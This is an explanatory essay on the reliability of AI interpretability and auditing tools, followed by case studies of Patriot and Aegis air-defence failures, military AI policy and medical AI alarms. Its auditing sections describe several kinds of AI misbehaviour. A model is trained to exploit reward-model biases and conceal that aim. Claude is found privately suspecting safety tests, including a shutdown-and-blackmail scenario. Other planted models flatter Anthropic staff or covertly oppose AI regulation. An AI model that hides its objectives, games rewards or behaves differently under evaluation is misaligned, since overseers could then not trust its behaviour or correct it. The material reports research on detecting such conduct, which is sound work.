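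Taking the highest score at any token instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, presumably because a few tokens in a million will score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues had more success with a probe that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

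The improved probe still did badly on other kinds of input. It missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

False alarms are also a problem, because attacks are rare. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. If 100 of every million requests were attacks and the probe caught 91 of them, as its results on short attacks suggest, it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about one flag in 78 would be an attack.

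A developer can reduce both kinds of error by combining the probe with a language model. The system lets low-scoring prompts through, flags high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. Another setting still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the savings are too large to be due to chance.

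When a probe flags a prompt, the developer learns that the prompt's activations resemble those of known attacks, but not how Gemini processes the prompt or what it would write in reply. The property the probe detects may not even affect the model's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, cites evidence that probes detect what a network encodes rather than what it uses. For example, a model that reads a sum written out in French probably encodes that the text is French, and a probe could detect this even if the model would add the numbers the same way in any language.

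Testers can check a misuse filter by counting the attacks it catches. A probe that is supposed to detect lying is harder to check. People can recognise a request for an attack by reading it, but they have few examples in which they know that a model lied without being told to. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and train a probe on the results, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

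### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only detect a property that someone thought to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method without this limit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to translate activations into ordinary text and back.

Both begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activation. If h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, the two models train to reduce the reconstruction loss

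L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning a higher reward for text that leads to a better copy.

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / V

Here V is the loss from guessing the average activation every time. A pair that did no better would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their text carried enough information to remove 60% to 80% of the squared error. This does not mean that 60% to 80% of the statements in the text are true, and the missing information could be important.

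Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during the later training. Paraphrasing the finished explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

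### The Russian replies and the rhyming mouse

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the verbalizer's explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

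The explanations suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's real first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the best evidence that the method is useful, because the method led them to a fault they could confirm without it.

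They also tested whether the text has any causal connection to what the model does. They reused the rhyming couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the word "rabbit", this time with Opus 4.6. In the explanation at the end of the first line, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at that point.

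This steering worked about half the time. In one success, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens or layers and the researchers changed only one. Even the successes might not show planning, since adding a vector derived from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

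Another experiment avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that it would receive a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They edited the explanations so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with this edit made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did, although the edit included no instruction to give an odd number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

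### Invented details and the cost of reading

The verbalizer also produces false details, which researchers call *confabulation*. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the rhyming example, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with more training.

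Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But these patterns could be measured only for claims about the text the model was reading, because those can be checked against the text. Auditors usually want to know what the model is inferring or planning, and the same patterns may not hold for claims about that.

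For this reason the researchers mostly use the explanations to suggest hypotheses. In one case a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

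The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would produce five million tokens of explanation. The researchers consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts this way, and an agent's transcript can easily be longer. Probes can therefore be used to monitor every request, while natural language autoencoders are better suited to investigating short passages that already look suspicious.

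### Measuring suspicion that a model does not state

Anthropic has used the method to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words, since a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. In one such test, Claude discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the verbalizer produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

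To measure how often such examples occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had the verbalizer explain the activation at each one. A language model then judged the explanations, and a transcript counted if at least one of its 50 showed awareness of an evaluation. Two of the researchers also judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

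*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports signs in Claude's internal states that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though Claude never stated a suspicion in that test. It was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

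Nobody can verify these rates, because there is no independent record of how a model interprets its situation. Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test is not a reliable check, because the model might then combine clues it had not combined while working, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

The researchers instead checked whether the measurement moved in the right direction when they changed something that should affect the model's suspicion. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more natural, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The rate fell or stayed the same on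 all eleven rewritten tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks make it likely that the method measures something related to evaluation awareness, but they do not make 26% a reliable figure. The rule that one explanation in 50 is enough has a large effect. If each explanation had just a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, 22% of transcripts would count as aware:

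1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.22

The very low rate on claude.ai shows that mistakes are much rarer than this in ordinary conversation, but they may be more common in text that resembles a test. In a sample of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Some of the explanations counted for SWE-bench named the benchmark's format, and a model could recognise a familiar format without concluding that someone is testing it.

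The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the number containing such statements. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand can easily miss the relevant sentence. But the explanations for tokens right beside that sentence did not show awareness either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare one test with another, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects anything.

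Without a ground truth to check readings of a model's internal states against, agreement between tools that work in different ways would be a partial substitute. Probes are one candidate, and The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* describes another, which picks out a small set of words that the model is reasoning with but has not written.

### The model with a hidden objective

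Auditors can test their methods properly only on a model whose hidden objective someone already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave it the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A model that learns to exploit its reward model's errors will score well without being more helpful.

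In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a preference against answers that advise people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide the reason when asked.

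Leaving out five biases makes it possible to tell whether the model learned an objective or just 47 habits, because only a model that aimed to please reward models would act on the other five. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Their model exploited biases that they had kept out of this second stage, which it could have learned about only from the invented documents.

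Four teams of researchers then investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed despite extensive efforts.

Several techniques could reveal the model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to conceal it when writing as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. When they made it write the user's next message, Marks told VentureBeat, "sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans." Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original study such messages revealed information about the biases in only 1.2% of samples, while asking the model to continue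 a third-person text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Even at the lower rate, an auditor would get about five revealing samples in 400. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features that became active when the model acted on its hidden objective, even in reply to innocuous requests.

The result shows that access matters, but not which kind made the difference, since the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. Techniques that work on one model also may not work on another. Both of the tricks that got the original model to reveal its objective almost completely failed on the Llama version after Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it to resist questioning. They found a sparse autoencoder feature in that model that became active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as quoting needless decimal places and recommending films. But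 they ran no audit, so they don't know whether an investigator would have noticed and understood the feature.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly to measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic reported a first attempt at this in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first idea. When another program combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate the agent's ability.

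Interpretability tools and training-data search were both important to these successes, but the tools turned out to depend on the data too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one that was not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the documents. An auditor of a real model could not count on this, because the documents that caused a problem might be very rare, or there might be no particular documents to find.

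In the 2026 experiment, the researchers removed this help by training both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, and by giving some agents no access to the model's training data. Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed an oddity such as chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations that described it as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected all the oddities.

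Reading activations can reveal what an auditor would otherwise probably miss, but it still failed in at least 85% of runs on a model in which researchers had planted a secret. The results also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The 2026 agents used a different model and software from those of 2025, so their 12% to 15% should not be compared with the earlier 13%.

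The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fake Oxford study almost at once. Agents with the data from all stages did worse, apparently because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and mostly searched there. The natural language autoencoder did raise these agents' success rate.

A broader comparison is less favourable to tools that read internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only converse with a model identified the behaviour about 37% of the time, with up to ten guesses allowed. The best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50% without reading internals.

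One of the models praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. A tool had the model write messages as various users, which produced the line "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent sent such messages back to the model, saw that its replies differed, and worked out both the behaviour and its trigger from the model's outputs alone.

Tools that read activations gave mixed results, though some gains were large. One of the models subtly argued against the regulation of AI. On one version of it, agents' success rate at finding this behaviour rose from 0% to 88% when they used an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. Their paper was published in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper on that method.

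They also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent that used it. Agents went back to ordinary conversation after trying a useful tool a few times, followed false leads, or mistook the hidden behaviour for a quirk. Measuring how often a tool's output contains the answer therefore overestimates how much the tool will help an audit. This is probably also true of human investigators, who have less patience than an AI agent for long lists of features.

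### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers many spots, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, some will pass. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

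*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. Its example is a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had never learned anything. From the activations for 300 sentences of film reviews, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe with labelled examples can learn which numbers go with praise. The probe learns this from the labelled reviews, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network understands sentiment.

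The paper cites comparable results for several other methods. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in untrained networks, and maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image model's decision can look just as plausible after someone randomises the model's weights. Some methods that intervene on a network have also produced explanations for random networks.

A fairly easy remedy for the simplest cases is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. With 20 such copies, the chance that the trained network's result beats all of theirs by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, and a finding can pass it and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Networks also often have backup routes, so researchers can switch off a component that normally produces a behaviour, see no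 change because another takes over, and wrongly conclude that the first did nothing.

None of this is a problem for the Gemini probes, because Google DeepMind judges them by the attacks they catch and makes no claim about how Gemini works. It is more of a problem for the verbalizer, a language model that began by imitating another model's guesses about what a language model might be processing. We should therefore expect its text to be plausible whether or not it is right.

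In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, a standard that plausible text alone cannot meet. To be predictive, an interpretation should let researchers identify in advance which inputs will make the model fail, so that they can test those inputs. They assess four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and conclude that none yet meets all three requirements.

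Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in their data is a man, they cannot tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only the first would mean that the model infers sex from profession. They can test this with a sentence in which the doctor is clearly a woman, because the neuron should be active only if it responds to doctors.

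The case of the Russian replies comes close to meeting this standard. The explanations led researchers to expect a particular fault in the training data, and their search could have found nothing. The evaluation-awareness rates have not yet been tested as strictly. An equally demanding test would be to use them to predict which good results in safety tests will not carry over to real use.

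## The Patriot missile system in 2003: readable software, unknown failures

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system ran on conventional software. Engineers had written the rules it used to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and they could read those rules. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In both cases the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crews did not know when to doubt it.

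A full mechanistic explanation of a neural network would give its developers roughly the knowledge that Patriot's engineers already had of their software. We can therefore use the shootdowns to see how much that kind of knowledge helps the people who have to use a system.

### A Tornado on its way home

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for its crew. It has two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

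Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

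The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its engineers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending towards that base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

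One of the criteria was the lack of a reply from the aircraft's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, which answers coded requests by radio. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could request an encrypted reply, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay and saw little of the wider air picture.

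Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts three independent failures: the classification, the IFF and the human who approved the launch. But these failures were not independent. According to the inquiry, an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification, and the Army had trained the crew to trust the classification. One silent transponder therefore weakened all three safeguards, making a shootdown far more likely than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. For example, if three independent safeguards each failed once in a hundred times, all three would fail together only once in a million.

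### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check each target again.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so this was in effect an order to fire. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

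Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor's seeker found the Hornet while searching for a target. US Central Command's inquiry concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, offers a possible link between the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks.

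Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the batteries were likely to make the same mistakes, because they used the same kind of radar and the same software on the same patch of sky. A second report therefore added much less evidence than it seemed to.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Commanders did not know which classifications to trust, so they gave up the reliable ones too. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

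### A good record on the wrong question

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a low error rate. But Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. (Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, because he includes a US F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the plane.)

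A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an alarm is right. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile engaged, so a large share of alarms could be false even if errors were very rare, as with the Gemini probes. The type of alarm also matters. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but the good results against ballistic missiles were no evidence of how reliable anti-radiation missile alarms were.

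### Why readable rules were not enough

An engineer who read Patriot's rules could say how it would classify an object with a given speed, course and IFF response. To predict the loss of the Tornado, the engineer would also have needed to know the approach path to a particular Kuwaiti airfield, the battery's location, and that an aircraft's IFF could fail without its crew noticing. None of these facts were in the code, and many of the conditions that lead to failures likewise lie outside the system.

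Because the software was readable, investigators could later identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones, which would have been much harder with a neural network. Someone who compared the rules with the approach path before the war could, in principle, have found the problem in time. Even so, the Defense Science Board reported that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents.

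An earlier Patriot failure shows that engineers can understand a fault completely and still not prevent the failure it causes. In 1991 a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding recounts that the system's timing became less precise the longer it ran, until it could no longer track incoming missiles accurately. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

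Some people also knew about the problems behind the 2003 failures before they happened. Operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor included it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Pilots worried about Patriot too. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White listed avoiding American Patriot missiles among his top concerns.

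So the failures were unknown mainly to the operators. Testing had produced some of the information they needed, but the Army had not passed it on.

### Training people in how the system fails

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew who had practised with this kind of error might have known to watch the track for a few more seconds. That delay would have been dangerous if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, so they would also have needed some idea of how likely that was.

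Hawley had been worried about automatic mode for decades. Patriot's designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Early studies suggested that the mode was too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, and after Patriot was used against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

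In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the risks. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom). Hawley reports this praise himself, but he claims less than the specialist did. He writes that human-factors researchers can predict quite well what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but are very weak at predicting when or how often. Someone who reads a system's design and knows the research can make an early list of failure modes, but has to learn their rates from testing and use.

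The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley agrees, but thinks control is of little use without expertise. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if a person has to press the button. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, by practicing on difficult cases instead of rote drills. Laboratory studies have found that people rely too heavily on automation.

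Ding is more sceptical that training would have helped. The IFF problems left operators with very little time or information for overruling the system, so he doubts that even experienced ones could have reduced the risk much. He puts more blame on a development process that consulted operators only when it was too late to change the design. His argument is more convincing for the Hornet than for the Tornado, where the British inquiry found both a training gap and something the crew could have done differently.

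The Army later added false-alarm scenarios to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal, describes another change, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires explicit consent to each engagement. His team successfully demonstrated training based on deliberate practice, but the Army did little to follow up. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script.

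### Aegis and its limits

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, uses automation differently from Patriot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a ship's officers write rules, called doctrine statements, for how Aegis should treat different kinds of target. The officers can require human approval before Aegis fires on some kinds and let it fire automatically on others, and they test the rules before relying on them. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

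Crews who write and rehearse the rules should learn a good deal about what their system will do, but they may still misunderstand it in a crisis. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking aircraft.

Ding traces part of the error to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator. The system's sea trials were also unrealistic. Threats came from a predictable area, and other aircraft left just before a test began, so crews could guess what was coming. Their success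 was therefore weak evidence of how they would perform when surprised.

A later Aegis case looks more like Patriot's. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. One crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the data network linking ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. IFF had also been malfunctioning. The cruiser's crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

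The *Gettysburg* and the aircraft carrier it was protecting had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea, and an official complained that their joint exercise had lasted only two days. Seck does not say what part Aegis's automation played, so the incident is not evidence against doctrine statements, but well-rehearsed rules help little when their inputs are wrong and nobody notices.

There is also no fair comparison of error rates, because Aegis and Patriot differ in their crews, missions and surrounding traffic. Crews who configure their own automation probably understand it better, but these cases cannot show that Aegis is safer.

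### From Patriot to Pentagon policy

In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires realistic testing, new tests after software changes, and training that helps operators understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Scharre, who had a leading role in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, calls the directive's requirements for reducing unintended engagements exhaustive. The Pentagon kept these main requirements when it revised the directive in January 2023, and the revised version was in force in early 2026.

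The directive calls for the knowledge that Patriot's crews lacked, but it cannot ensure that crews get it. Hawley points out that air-defence systems had already operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet it by putting a "warm body" at the controls. The directive also does not require its special senior review for some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, such as Patriot and Aegis.

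In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, set a standard of "justified confidence". Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the term from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. The commission concluded that traditional testing could not provide such grounds for AI, partly because the limits of an AI system's competence are hard to anticipate. Jane Pinelis, who led test and evaluation at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also made justified confidence the aim of testing.

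Soldiers can also trust a system too little. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn in *Trusted Partners* that they will then waste a capable one. They found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to make the technology more trustworthy, for example by making it more transparent or robust. Patriot's crews would also have needed research on how people trust machines.

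Traditional military testing first checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, then whether representative users can carry out a mission with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, argues that this sequence does not work for AI because models will encounter conditions that their training data did not include. It recommends monitoring models in use and regularly retraining and retesting them. At the time, the department had no standard, repeatable process for doing this.

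Hawley's team found that changes to Patriot's design also changed how crews had to use it, and so what they needed to learn. If an AI model is retrained every month, operators may rely on their experience of failures it no longer has and not know about its new ones. Each update would require testing the operators as well as the model.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a weapon can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. This would address Ding's complaint that operators' objections come too late. But no certifier in the 1980s could have known how many friendly aircraft would fly past Patriot batteries in 2003, or by which routes. A certified weapon would still need testing for each new theatre of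 war.

### Language models and autonomous weapons

In early 2026 the reliability of AI weapons became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

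In a public statement in February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

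Amodei objected on grounds of reliability, but Parnell's reply was mainly about who should decide. Parnell's assurance about human involvement would not settle whether the models were reliable, since a person approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew. Amodei gave no failure rates, and his general statement that frontier models are unreliable did not distinguish between tasks. A model might recognise incoming drones well enough over open sea but still be dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Testers would have to measure its errors in each setting and then check whether its supervisors could recognise them in time.

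## Two medical systems: a sepsis alarm and an eye-disease test

Two AI systems used in American hospitals and clinics reached patients by different routes. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the alarm before outside researchers published a large test of it. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, had to pass a trial before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would authorise it.

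The sepsis alarm did badly in independent tests and the eye test met its targets, even though the alarm was easier for its developers to understand. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic's engineers could look up every weight and know what it did, though outsiders knew little because the model was proprietary. IDx-DR, the eye test, relies mostly on neural networks.

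### How often an alarm is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor looking at an alarm needs a different figure, the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on how common the disease is. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of patients who have the disease, then

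PPV = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

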